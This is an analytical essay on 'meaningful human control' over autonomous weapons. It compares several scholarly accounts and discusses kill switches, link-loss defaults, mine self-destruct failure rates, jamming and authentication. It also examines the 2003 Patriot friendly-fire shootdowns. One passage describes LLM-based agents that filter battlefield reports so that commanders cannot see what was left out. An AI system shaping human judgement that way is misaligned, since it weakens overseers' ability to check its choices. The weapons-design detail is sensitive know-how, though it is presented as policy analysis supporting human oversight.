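The phrase "meaningful human control" dates from Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013). British ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control. But their defence ministry's 2011 doctrine said that moving from a drone that reports targets to one that fires by itself was "only a small technical step", and that this could be legal. Article 36 wanted the government to explain what the promised control consisted of.

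The advocacy group Article 36 sets three requirements for sufficient human control. The operator and planners must have enough information about the target area, the reason for proposing each target, the aim of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A person must start the attack with a positive action. The people responsible must answer for the result. Article 36 doesn't accept setting a mission's parameters as sufficient control on its own, because somebody always sets them.

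These requirements apply to each individual attack. One attack may include several targets, but Article 36 (2016) warns that armies could stretch the term "attack" to cover a whole campaign. It argues that a machine must not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. A weapon that operates for a long time may also need a way to stop it. This account therefore emphasises an override that works between attacks, and doesn't require every weapon to have an abort command.

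**Horowitz and Scharre** start from how soldiers use weapons today. Their standard requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions, and to have enough information about the target, weapon and circumstances to judge whether the attack is lawful. It also requires that the weapon be properly designed and tested, and its operators properly trained, so that people can control it effectively.

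Horowitz and Scharre explicitly reject a general duty to provide an abort command. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, had proposed that people must always be able to suspend an attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that nobody has ever been able to call back a thrown rock, and that we can't use a definition that most weapons in history would fail to explain what is new about autonomy.

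This argument works well for rocks and shells but less well for weapons that search for their targets. A shell lands within a minute or so, near where someone aimed it. A loitering munition may select its target two hours after anyone last thought about the attack, so its user has much more reason to want an abort command.

The two accounts also differ on what the standard is for. Horowitz and Scharre describe two schools of thought. One treats meaningful human control as a way to design and use weapons so that they comply with existing law. The other treats it as a separate requirement, so a weapon could obey every other law of war and still be illegal. Article 36 wants an explicit new rule. Horowitz and Scharre leave the question open but stress compliance with existing law.

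Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, based their 2018 account on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. Liu and Xu explain in *Human-controllable AI* (2025) that, under this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A sleepwalker who breaks a vase is not responsible, because no reason against breaking it would have stopped him.

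For machines, the two conditions are usually called tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the machine's behaviour changes when the morally relevant facts change. Tracing means that one can trace the outcome to at least one person who understood what the machine could do and accepted responsibility for it. Neither condition explicitly requires an override. A weapon that reliably broke off its attack when civilians appeared might meet the tracking condition without one. An operator who didn't understand the weapon would fail the tracing condition even if they could override it.

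**The SIPRI–ICRC study** turns the question into a set of practical limits. Boulanin and colleagues want users to have reasonable certainty about a weapon's effects in the place where they use it, and to exercise their own judgement in each specific attack. They propose three kinds of control:

- limits on the weapon, including its type of target, area, duration and effects, and a mechanism that makes it stop or return if it malfunctions or leaves its limits;
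- control of the environment, for example by keeping civilians out of the area;
- human-machine interaction, which means that trained people supervise the weapon and can intervene where necessary.

The right combination depends on the task. For instance, a shorter flight can partly make up for weaker supervision. But according to the study, decisions made during development or planning can't replace control when someone uses the weapon, and a supervisor should seldom be the only safeguard.

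### A two-hour hunt for radars

Suppose an army launches a loitering munition similar to the Harpy to look for air-defence radars over countryside with a few villages. It carries one warhead and can search for two hours. The commander has checked recent pictures and seen no radar near any homes. After launch, the munition sends nothing back and accepts no commands. Ninety minutes later, the crew of a mobile radar parks next to a block of flats and switches the radar on.

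The radar is still a military target, but an attack could now kill the families in the flats next door. A commander who knew about them would have to decide whether the radar was worth that risk. The munition recognises the radar's signal but has no information about the flats.

The commander's information is good at launch but becomes less accurate with time. A radar truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour can cover about seven kilometres in ten minutes and 80 in two hours. For this reason, Article 36 argues that a longer search over a wider area always means less control when the surroundings are equally complex.

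Applying the four accounts to this case takes some interpretation. The table compares the munition as described with a version that has a working link, a camera and an operator who can veto the attack.

| Account | No link | Link, camera and veto |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Fails, because nobody judges this radar at the time of the attack | Passes if the operator has enough information and time |
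| Horowitz and Scharre | Can pass if the commander knew enough at launch and the weapon was well tested | Passes on the same conditions, but the link is optional |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Fails, because the munition attacks whether or not the flats are there | Passes if the operator notices the flats, understands their importance and can respond |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Probably fails without a shorter flight, a smaller area or fewer civilians | Probably passes if the other limits stay in place |

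The clearest disagreement is between Article 36 and Horowitz and Scharre, over whether it is enough for the commander to know the area at launch. Both can agree that the commander launched the munition deliberately and should answer for the result. Horowitz and Scharre think a weapon that nobody can recall may still be under effective control if a trained person understands how it will behave. Article 36 wants a person to judge the particular radar in the circumstances at the time.

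However, Horowitz and Scharre would not have to approve this launch. Their account permits the munition when the commander knows enough at launch, and a commander who knew that mobile radars often park in villages would lack the information they require. What the commander knows at launch may be out of date within two hours.

The accounts differ less if the munition hunts over an empty stretch of sea. There are no flats to avoid hitting, and if the army can exclude civilian ships, the surroundings provide much of the protection that a supervisor otherwise would. Article 36 accepts that a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a smaller area of land, but it would still object that nobody had judged the specific target.

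The two positions differ again if the drone has six missiles and no link. Article 36 says that control stops being meaningful when a weapon makes several attacks that each need timely consideration. Horowitz and Scharre have no equivalent rule, but they worry that a malfunctioning autonomous weapon could attack many wrong targets. They would therefore need much stronger evidence from testing to accept six missiles than to accept one warhead.

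Of the four, the SIPRI–ICRC approach is the most useful for judging a real weapon, because an assessor can check the length of the flight, the size of the area and whether anyone lives there. However, it gives no threshold, so an assessor can use it to explain why a 10-minute flight is safer than a two-hour one, but not to decide whether 40 minutes is acceptable.

### Is the phrase too vague?

Critics complain that after more than a decade of debate, nobody knows what "meaningful" means in "meaningful human control." Amoroso and Tamburrini observe in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that even supporters of the standard disagree about its content. Holland Michel (2026) writes in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* that some people take it to require a human hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer can exercise it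 by writing the targeting code. Governments with such different interpretations could sign the same promise without changing what they do.

Article 36 replies that "appropriate", "sufficient" or any other adjective would be just as vague until states defined the control they wanted. The government experts have since come to prefer "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which uses one of those adjectives and is hardly clearer. The law of war also relies on inexact words. It forbids attacks that would cause "excessive" civilian harm but sets no exact threshold, and commanders have to apply it anyway.

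That defence works for a general principle, but not for a test used to decide whether a particular munition is acceptable. The radar example shows how much the result depends on whose version one uses. Narrower tests would help. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* bases one on time, geography and discernment. States could then debate specific limits in minutes and square kilometres instead of the meaning of adjectives.

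### Judgement before launch

Another criticism is that the debate focuses too much on the operator. *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, an essay on the national security law website Just Security, traces human judgement through a weapon's whole life. Engineers choose the training data and design the screen. Commanders decide where, when and against what to use the weapon. Operators guide it, watch it and end attacks, but they may be tired or overloaded and in some ways have the least control.

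This is largely true. An engineer who notices that the software confuses tractors with tanks can prevent more mistaken attacks than an operator who vetoes a single one. The staff who checked the countryside for radars near homes did more to protect civilians than a supervisor watching fifty screens could have.

But nobody who worked on the munition beforehand could know that a radar crew would park beside those flats. The essay concedes that commanders rarely know how an environment will change. Boulanin and colleagues are therefore more convincing when they argue that early decisions should limit what can go wrong, while a person keeps control over the specific attack.

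Software can also weaken human judgement before launch. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, considers AI agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Such an agent could combine reports from drones, radars and intercepted messages, select which to rely on, and send another drone where the information was uncertain. The commander would see a clear summary of the battlefield but have little idea what the agent had left out. Davidovic concludes that armies can't currently justify using some of these agents in lethal operations, because people would be judging a situation the software had already interpreted.

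She admits that it is unclear how far armies have used agents this way. Human analysts also filter what a commander sees, but the commander can question them about what they discarded and why, whereas an agent's explanation may not reflect what determined its choice. Her argument is strongest against relying on judgement before launch as the only form of control, because commanders may exercise less judgement than they appear to.

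### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that "control" is the wrong word because it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. Many Western armies use mission command, in which an officer explains an operation's purpose and limits, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues want people to direct capable machines in a similar way.

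Good commanders do not approve every shot, and the proposal has the advantage of making them state clearly what they want and what risks they accept. But mission command works because subordinates are people. A lieutenant ordered to destroy the radar can see the flats, understand that the commander wouldn't want to kill the families in them, and ask about the order or refuse it. The munition can't do this, nor can a court try it as it could the lieutenant. Article 36 points out that the law of war addresses only human beings.

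Hepworth and colleagues partly concede the difficulty, answering "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command. Until machines can meet those principles reliably, "command" would in practice be a more appealing name for limits set in advance. DiNapoli, who also writes from inside a military, sees no need to give up "control". He argues that the Pentagon already applies something like meaningful human control when it selects targets, though disjointedly.

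### A switch that nobody uses

Holland Michel objects that an army could satisfy the usual proposals by installing "a kill-switch that you'll never touch". A person can have every means of intervening and still pay no attention. He would replace "meaningful" human control with "mindful" control, which requires the user to be present, undistracted and thinking about the decision. The weapon's screen could help, for example by making the user check another source for signs of nearby civilians before approving an attack.

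An override that nobody has needed may still be worth having, just as a building is safer with a fire extinguisher that nobody has used. But this is true only if the supervisor would notice when the weapon made a mistake. If a supervisor has watched a thousand attacks and vetoed none, either the weapon has made no mistakes or the supervisor has missed them, and an investigator can't tell which from the record alone.

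The "mindful" standard also has problems. Holland Michel calls it measurable, but recording whether an operator opened a second image is much easier than recording whether they thought about it. He also writes that nobody can rush a mindful act. A ship's crew with 50 seconds to stop four missiles has to rush, so his standard would either forbid automatic missile defence or have to apply instead to the earlier decision to switch it on.

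The second reading is more sensible, and it brings his proposal closer to meaningful human control than he suggests. The crew would have to think carefully about when to use the automatic mode and then keep watching while it was on. In the radar hunt, an operator with a link has minutes rather than seconds, so lack of time does not excuse approving a target without looking at what stands next to it.

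## Choosing the stop mechanism and what happens when the link fails

An operator who notices that a target radar is beside a block of flats can stop the attack only if the munition can still receive a command. Some stop mechanisms depend on a communications link, which an enemy will try to jam. Others work without a link, but an operator can't use them to respond to something unexpected, such as a radar crew parking next to homes.

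### Stopping a weapon by radio

An abort command requires a working link and a weapon that still has time to change course. After an abort, a loitering munition keeps circling and is still armed. Recent versions of the American Tomahawk cruise missile have a satellite link that lets the crew redirect it to another target or make it circle. But a cruise missile cannot land, so somebody has to decide where it will come down. Planners can choose a harmless crash site or a second target before launch. If they have to choose during the flight, they will probably check the new site or target less carefully than they checked the original target.

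Rocket ranges use a harsher method called flight termination. A safety officer tracks the rocket and sends a destruct signal if it leaves its permitted corridor. Explosive charges then split the fuel tanks or the motor casing, so the rocket loses thrust and breaks up. When the space shuttle Challenger disintegrated in 1986, its two boosters kept flying until an Air Force officer destroyed them this way. The debris still falls, which is one reason ranges launch over the sea or empty land.

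A rocket's flight termination system normally has its own power and wiring, separate from the guidance system. Autonomous weapons need the same separation, because a kill switch that runs on the targeting computer could fail along with it. Some rockets now carry an independent computer that ends the flight without a signal from the ground. Even a correct command can take effect too slowly. On the first full Starship launch in April 2023, the rocket held together for about 40 seconds after the onboard system fired its charges.

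A ground robot can have an emergency stop button on the vehicle or on a handheld radio. The button on the vehicle is useful in a workshop, but it would be too dangerous to reach if the robot were shooting at the wrong people. DARPA, the American military's research agency, required radio stops on the driverless vehicles in its desert races of 2004 and 2005. One setting paused the vehicle and another disabled it, much like an abort command and a kill switch. On an armed robot, the stop also has to prevent the gun from firing, since a parked vehicle can still shoot.

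All these commands fail if the signal does not arrive. A designer can avoid that problem by having the control station send a short message every second that allows the robot to continue, and programming the robot to halt when the messages stop. Jamming would then stop the robot instead of preventing the operator from stopping it.

The disadvantage is that an enemy with a jammer, or a hill that blocks reception, can halt the robot. Designers therefore allow for short gaps in the signal. If a robot moving at 10 kilometres an hour is allowed five seconds without a signal, it travels about 14 metres before it begins to stop. A gun that fires ten rounds a second could fire 50 rounds in that time, so the gun should probably be set to stop sooner than the wheels.

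### Stopping a weapon without a link

An area limit makes the weapon turn back, land or disarm itself when it reaches the edge of a permitted zone. This fails if the weapon's estimate of its position is wrong, which is likely when an enemy jams satellite navigation or broadcasts false signals. The weapon can then navigate by its motion sensors or camera, but its estimate may still be off by some distance.

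Planners have to leave a margin for that error. Suppose they want to keep a drone inside a square with sides of 10 kilometres. If its estimated position could be wrong by 500 metres, they have to draw the limit 500 metres inside each edge, which leaves 81 of the 100 square kilometres. An error of two kilometres leaves 36.

Russell would also require area limits on civilian drones to make them harder to turn into weapons. Manufacturers might not keep such limits voluntarily. In January 2025, DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, replaced most of its enforced no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss.

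Time limits are more robust because an enemy can't jam a clock inside the weapon. But a timer does nothing until it runs out. Without an area limit, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour for two hours could end up 200 kilometres away.

When the time is up, the weapon has to make itself safe. Self-destruction fails if the charge doesn't fire. With self-neutralisation, a person who finds the weapon can't tell whether the mechanism worked. Self-deactivation is the least likely to fail because every battery eventually runs out, but that can take months.

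The last mechanism keeps the targeting computer from firing the weapon. Russell proposes building remotely piloted weapons "with no connection between onboard processors and firing circuits". The computer could aim the gun, but only the operator's command could fire it, and a weapon that lost its link would not shoot. The hardware would enforce operator approval for each attack, and a software update could not remove that requirement, whereas an army could switch off an approval step in a menu within seconds.

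Someone with time and a workshop could still rebuild the weapon. The separation also suits guns better than single-use drones. A gun needs a firing command for every burst, but a drone with an armed warhead may explode on impact, so whoever steers it controls the attack. For such a drone, the operator's separate command would have to control whether the warhead arms.

### Safe states

A machine's safe state is the condition it should enter after a fault. For a ground robot, this usually means halting with the gun locked. The robot can have spring-loaded brakes that need electric power to stay open, so that it stops if the power fails. It then stands in the open, where the enemy may capture its gun, ammunition and software. An investigator can learn a lot from a captured computer, as the unencrypted memory in the Zaporizhzhia drone shows. An army might accept losing the robot to protect civilians,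 but it will want the robot to erase its data before the enemy reaches it.

An aircraft comes down when its motors stop, so a safe stop must include a place for it to go. A small drone with rotors falls almost straight down, while one with wings glides to a place nobody has chosen. Disarming the warhead first helps, but a long-range attack drone can weigh 200 kilograms, enough to kill people without exploding.

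The safe state can also change during a flight. A drone can self-destruct over the open sea with little risk to anyone, but over a crowded market it would be safer to fly on for another minute and crash in a field. A single response for the whole flight will therefore be wrong in some places.

Defensive weapons pose a different problem, because a ship's crew may still need the gun they have just stopped. They might reasonably prefer it to hold fire but keep tracking targets, so that they can resume firing within a second or two.

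### What the mine rules require

Governments already have rules for weapons that must become harmless without an operator. Landmines fall outside the definition of autonomous weapons, but they also wait out of contact for whatever comes along. The United Nations' *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the CCW, sets numerical limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft, rockets or artillery. It has been in force since December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to its United Nations treaty record.

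At least 90% of activated mines must self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 may remain after a month, and up to ten may still work after four months.

The stricter limit is easier to meet than it looks, because it applies to the two mechanisms together. If self-destruction fails in 10% of mines and the backup fails in 1%, and the failures are independent, both fail in 0.1%:

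0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

Two fairly ordinary mechanisms can therefore achieve a reliability that would be hard to get from one. The calculation doesn't hold if the same cause, such as a hard landing, damages both. A battery that runs out is a good backup because a flat battery that prevents an electronic self-destruct charge from firing also deactivates the mine.

For the same reason, an autonomous drone could combine a radio abort command with a timer, which would keep running if jamming blocked the command.

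The rules have large gaps. Scattered mines meant for vehicles need these mechanisms only "to the extent feasible". Hand-laid anti-personnel mines can lack them if soldiers fence, mark and monitor the area to keep civilians out, and clear the mines before leaving. States joining the protocol could also postpone the requirements for older mines by up to nine years.

### How self-destructing mines performed

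American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines during the 1991 Gulf War, with timers that could be set to four hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The Pentagon claimed that only one mine in 10,000 failed to self-destruct, which would have left about 12 duds. After the war, a contractor called CMS cleared one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield and reported finding 1,977 duds. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes the discrepancy.

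The contractor's total is also questionable, because it includes 746 RAAM anti-tank mines, although the Pentagon said its forces had fired only 432. Counting only Gator mines, which aircraft dropped, gives a safer comparison. The contractor found 1,046 Gator duds, and American forces reported dropping 116,770 Gators. Even if there were no duds in Iraq or the other six sectors, the failure rate was at least 0.9%, about 90 times what the Pentagon claimed.

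The U.S. Department of Defense objected that the auditors had confused mines with other unexploded weapons and so exaggerated the failure rate. This doesn't explain the Gator figure, because CMS listed mines separately from the roughly 118,000 other duds it found. The Pentagon also suggested that CMS might have misidentified some of the weapons, which is possible, but GAO replied that the Pentagon had offered no alternative data. The Pentagon's project manager for mines had visited the clearance work and judged the contractor's records thorough and accurate.

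The Army's field manual suggests that the contractor's figure is plausible. It warned that 2 to 5% of scattered mines fail to self-destruct as intended, which would mean between 2,360 and 5,900 duds. Yet it also said nearby that no mines should remain after the self-destruct time.

Test results also varied. The Pentagon's mine office reported that it had tested almost 67,000 self-destructing mines at a proving ground and that none were left live. In another test, 66 of 564 Volcano mines failed, but only one of those was a dud that could still explode. An Army study found that over 10% of RAAM mines with long timers were duds. Soldiers in Kuwait also had to deal with blowing sand, and according to Army manuals, sand, snow, slopes and hard surfaces make these mines less reliable.

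The protocol, which came after the war, allows up to 10% of mines to fail to self-destruct, so a failure rate of 1% or even 5% is well within that limit. We can't tell from the contractor's count whether the mines would also have met the limit of one in 1,000 after 120 days, because that limit applies only to mines that still "function as a mine".

A mine that no longer functions can still kill. CMS staff believed that Gator duds had exploded untouched more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the desert heat. Their batteries should have died long before. Such a mine would meet the protocol's deactivation requirement but could still kill a child who picked it up.

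The timers also protected only those who knew where the mines were and when the countdown had started. According to one Army report, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without recording or reporting them, and American units later found themselves driving through the minefields. Because of this experience with timers, the Pentagon's postwar reports recommended mines that soldiers could also turn on and off remotely.

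Self-destruction is still much better than nothing, since ordinary mines stay dangerous for years. But an army planning to use autonomous drones should expect a failure rate closer to 1 in 100 than 1 in 10,000. If it launched a million drones that had to self-destruct and 1% failed, it would leave 10,000 unexploded drones on the ground.

### Jamming takes away the override

Unlike scattered mines, most drones have a link to their operator, and jamming it is one of the cheapest ways to defeat them. Armies respond by adding software that can finish the attack on its own. When jamming cuts the link, the software takes over and the operator can no longer override it.

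If drones are set to carry on attacking after they lose their link, every attack this adds is one the army can't call off. Suppose an army launches 100 drones and jamming cuts the link to 60. If drones turn back when they lose contact, 40 attack. If they carry on, all 100 attack, but nobody can stop the extra 60.

Drones in the war in Ukraine have relied on the link to different degrees. The drone that lost its link in November 2025 continued towards a tank that its pilot had already chosen. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service smuggled drones close to Russian air bases in lorries and flew them over mobile phone networks. It said that if the drones lost the signal, they could use artificial intelligence to help them continue along a planned route. Some Russian V2U drones and the drones that flew to Zaporizhzhia had no link at all. A designer who expects the link to be lost can save weight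 and money by leaving it out.

When the link fails, the operator loses more control over some of these drones than others. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last kilometre to its target in 36 seconds. If jamming cuts the link at the start of that kilometre, the operator can't override the drone for those 36 seconds, but has already chosen the target. If jamming cuts the link at the start of a two-hour search, the operator can't override the drone for two hours, and it may attack something nobody has seen.

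Political theorist Elke Schwarz and lawyer Jessica Dorsey argue in Asia Times that an enemy's conduct does not release a state from its legal obligations. They are right, but a commander whose drones keep losing contact will also want an alternative that works.

### Fibre-optic control

The most successful alternative in Ukraine is a very thin glass fibre that the drone unwinds behind it. The fibre carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. Radio jamming doesn't affect it, and the drone doesn't have to transmit anything that would reveal its position.

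Russian forces began using these drones in large numbers in 2024. In early 2025 they used them against the roads that supplied Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region, where jammers had given vehicles some protection. Ukraine also adopted the drones. Typical cables in 2025 were 10 to 20 kilometres long, and manufacturers were working on longer ones.

A fibre-optic cable allows better human control than most radio links. Radio video often breaks up when a drone drops behind trees or buildings just before impact, which is when the pilot most needs to see who is there. With a fibre, the pilot can watch the whole approach and still turn the drone away.

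The cable also has drawbacks. The spool adds weight, which reduces the explosive the drone can carry or the distance it can fly. The fibre can snag on branches or break, and the pilot has to avoid sharp turns around obstacles. A cable is also unsuitable for drones that fly hundreds of kilometres.

Fibre-optic cables let drones resist jamming without software that selects targets. However, each drone still needs its own pilot, so the number of pilots limits the number of attacks. Cables can therefore help an army that mainly wants its existing pilots to get through the jamming, but an army that wants a few people to launch thousands of drones at once has little use for them and will be more tempted by autonomy.

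### What a weapon should do when it loses contact

Every weapon with a link needs a default behaviour for when the link fails. This includes drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, since the cable can break.

| Default | Effect on the attack | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Cancels it | The drone may get lost, or bring a live warhead back to its own side |
| Loiter | Delays it | An armed drone circles overhead until its fuel or battery runs low, and then needs another default |
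| Land or halt | Cancels it | Civilians or the enemy may find an armed weapon |
| Self-destruct | Cancels it permanently | The explosion or debris may hurt people, and a brief fault can destroy a working weapon |
| Continue | Lets it go ahead | Nobody can correct a mistake |

Returning to base seems to suit a reusable drone, but it depends on the drone knowing where it is and on software that people rarely see in action. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. It should have returned to base, but because of a software fault it flew about 23 miles in the wrong direction and entered restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control.

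The year before, operators had lost control of an American Reaper drone over Afghanistan. It was heading for the border, so the US Air Force sent a fighter to shoot it down. Shooting down a runaway weapon is a last-resort override that needs no link, but an army could hardly rely on it for a swarm.

Many single-use drones can't return because they lack the range or have no way to land safely. They have to loiter, come down somewhere or continue. Loitering helps with brief interruptions, since a drone that circles for two minutes may regain contact. But an enemy who notices the pattern can keep jamming until the drone's battery is nearly empty.

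What a weapon does by default when it loses its link should depend on what a person has already approved. If nobody has approved a target, the weapon should break off. If the operator has approved a particular tank and the drone is seconds away, continuing may be reasonable, because breaking off would let the enemy stop an approved attack by jamming the link. The approval should expire quickly, though, and the drone should not look for another target if it loses sight of the tank.

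The American directive used to include part of this rule. Its 2012 version required designers to make sure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle would not, after losing communications, select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version dropped this clause, and with it an explicit instruction about what must happen when the link fails. The change may matter little for semi-autonomous weapons, since they are still defined as weapons intended to attack only what an operator has selected.

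The 2023 version of the U.S. Department of Defense directive doesn't set a general default for what autonomous weapons should do when the link fails either. One of its definitions requires that people be able to intervene in an operator-supervised weapon even when the weapon system fails, and another lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Under a literal reading, a weapon whose only override is a radio that the enemy can jam would not count as supervised. This matters because the directive exempts some supervised defensive weapons from review by senior officials.

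The rewrite President Trump ordered may change these rules again. He gave the Pentagon 90 days and told it to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement.

### Could an enemy seize the switch?

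Military planners object, with good reason, that an enemy might learn to use remote kill switches. If one code could stop every drone in an army, an enemy would gain more by stealing it than by jamming the drones. American intercontinental missiles carry destruct systems on test flights but not when they are on duty, and one common argument for leaving them out is that an enemy might trigger them.

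Outsiders often can't establish whether an enemy has taken control of a weapon. In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170 stealth drone, largely intact, and claimed to have brought it down by electronic means. American officials blamed a malfunction.

Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed the American directive and noticed that the Pentagon had deleted a reference to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". An official explained that the word "control" had caused confusion. The directive still requires protection against tampering, proportionate to the harm unauthorised people could do by interfering, so the deletion is less worrying than it looks.

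The technical reply to the objection is authentication. The weapon acts only on messages that prove the sender has a secret key without revealing it. Each message also has to be new, so an enemy can't record a stop command and play it back later. If every weapon has a different key, capturing one doesn't give the enemy the keys to the others. Armies already protect other communications in similar ways. But authentication can't get a message through jamming, and it doesn't help if someone inside the army gives the keys away.

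The danger also depends on what the switch can do. Forging a stop command gives an enemy roughly the same result as shooting the drone down, whereas an enemy who can send the drone a new target can use it as a weapon. An army can therefore reduce the risk by giving the stop mechanism its own receiver, which can end an attack but can't start or redirect one. A forged stop command is still a serious danger for missile defences, because a missile could sink a ship if its guns stop firing for a few seconds. But the ship's crew are close to the guns, so they can use an onboard switch that has no radio.

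Nuclear weapons provide the best-known precedent for protecting such controls. Since the 1960s the United States has fitted many of them with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. One early concern was that unauthorized people might gain control of American weapons stationed in allied countries. The locks show that a government can trust codes to protect its most dangerous weapons and still be able to use them.

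Permissive action links are a poor precedent for an abort command because they work before launch and can't call a missile back. They are more like approval for each attack, or Russell's separation between the computer and the firing circuit. A bomb stays locked if the code for its permissive action link doesn't arrive, but an attack goes ahead if the abort command doesn't arrive.

Even a well-designed safeguard depends on its operators being willing to use it. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the codes that unlocked its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977, so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. A commander who worries more about a drone failing to attack than about it attacking the wrong target would have a similar reason to set the longest time limit, the widest area and "continue" as the default.

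## Checking that the operator can intervene in time

An abort command works only if the operator sends it in time. The time needed to stop a weapon includes the seconds or minutes the operator takes to work out what is happening. Armed forces have shot down their own aircraft and a full airliner while people who could have prevented it were at the controls.

### Five steps to using an override

Suppose a drone has marked a tractor as an armoured vehicle and its supervisor can veto the attack. The supervisor first has to notice the new mark on a screen that may show several drones, and then see from the picture that the vehicle could be a tractor. Next, the supervisor has to doubt the software, which may have been right about the last fifty vehicles, and decide that letting a possible enemy vehicle go is better than killing a farmer. Finally, the supervisor has to find and use the abort control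 for this drone, not the control beside it.

Failing at any step lets the attack go ahead. If a supervisor managed each step 90% of the time, and the steps were independent, the veto would work only 59% of the time:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

Perfecting one step, for example with an alarm that nobody could miss, would raise this to 66%. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why an army can improve its screens or radios and still have an override that often fails.

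Getting the operator to doubt the machine is probably the hardest step to improve with equipment. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. An operator whose only information comes from the machine has little to check the recommendation against.

### The Tornado, March 2003

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes of the American Patriot air-defence system. In semi-automatic mode, the system doesn't fire until an operator authorises the attack, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight. In principle, therefore, the crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had several chances to intervene.

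At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado returning from Iraq had just begun to descend towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes what happened. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The system's computer matched the Tornado's flight path to its stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The crew's display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them.

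They could check the symbol with identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends a signal to an aircraft and waits for a coded reply. The battery's encrypted IFF was working, but the Tornado didn't answer, most likely because of a power failure that its crew couldn't see. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. A missile would not have answered either, so the battery crew could not tell from the lack of a reply whether the symbol was a missile or an aircraft.

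The crew had little other information. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They had no wider picture of the aircraft around them and about one minute to decide.

The crew fired and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator, whom the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) names as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found the crew had followed their procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense".

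### The F/A-18, ten days later

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders tried to add a second check before each launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April a Patriot missile nevertheless hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

According to Hawley, radar interference created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the batteries to prepare, but he had forgotten or didn't know that they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and detected the F/A-18 instead.

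*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reported a different explanation from US Central Command. According to Central Command, one battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery also reported a missile. Each report made the other operators more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

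The two accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire. If Hawley is right, the extra safeguard failed because one order both prepared the launchers and let them fire. If Central Command is right, people confirmed the target several times, but they presumably relied on similar radars and software, so their agreement was weaker evidence than they thought.

Either way, the abort command made no difference. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not ending the attack after launch. Hawley thinks the board was judging in hindsight, since he doubts the crew knew their missile was chasing a friendly jet. Central Command later announced it would not discipline anyone.

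Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft. Nobody was hurt.

### What the investigators concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage. But the board identified three problems behind the friendly-fire incidents. The encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence systems didn't share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone". And the Army had trained its operators to trust largely automatic software that was better suited to heavy missile attacks.

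During the invasion, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 4,000 for a missile, it would have raised about ten false alarms alongside nine real ones, and an operator who trusted every alarm would have been wrong about half the time. The actual record was better but still bad. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American units, two of which (18%) were against friendly aircraft.

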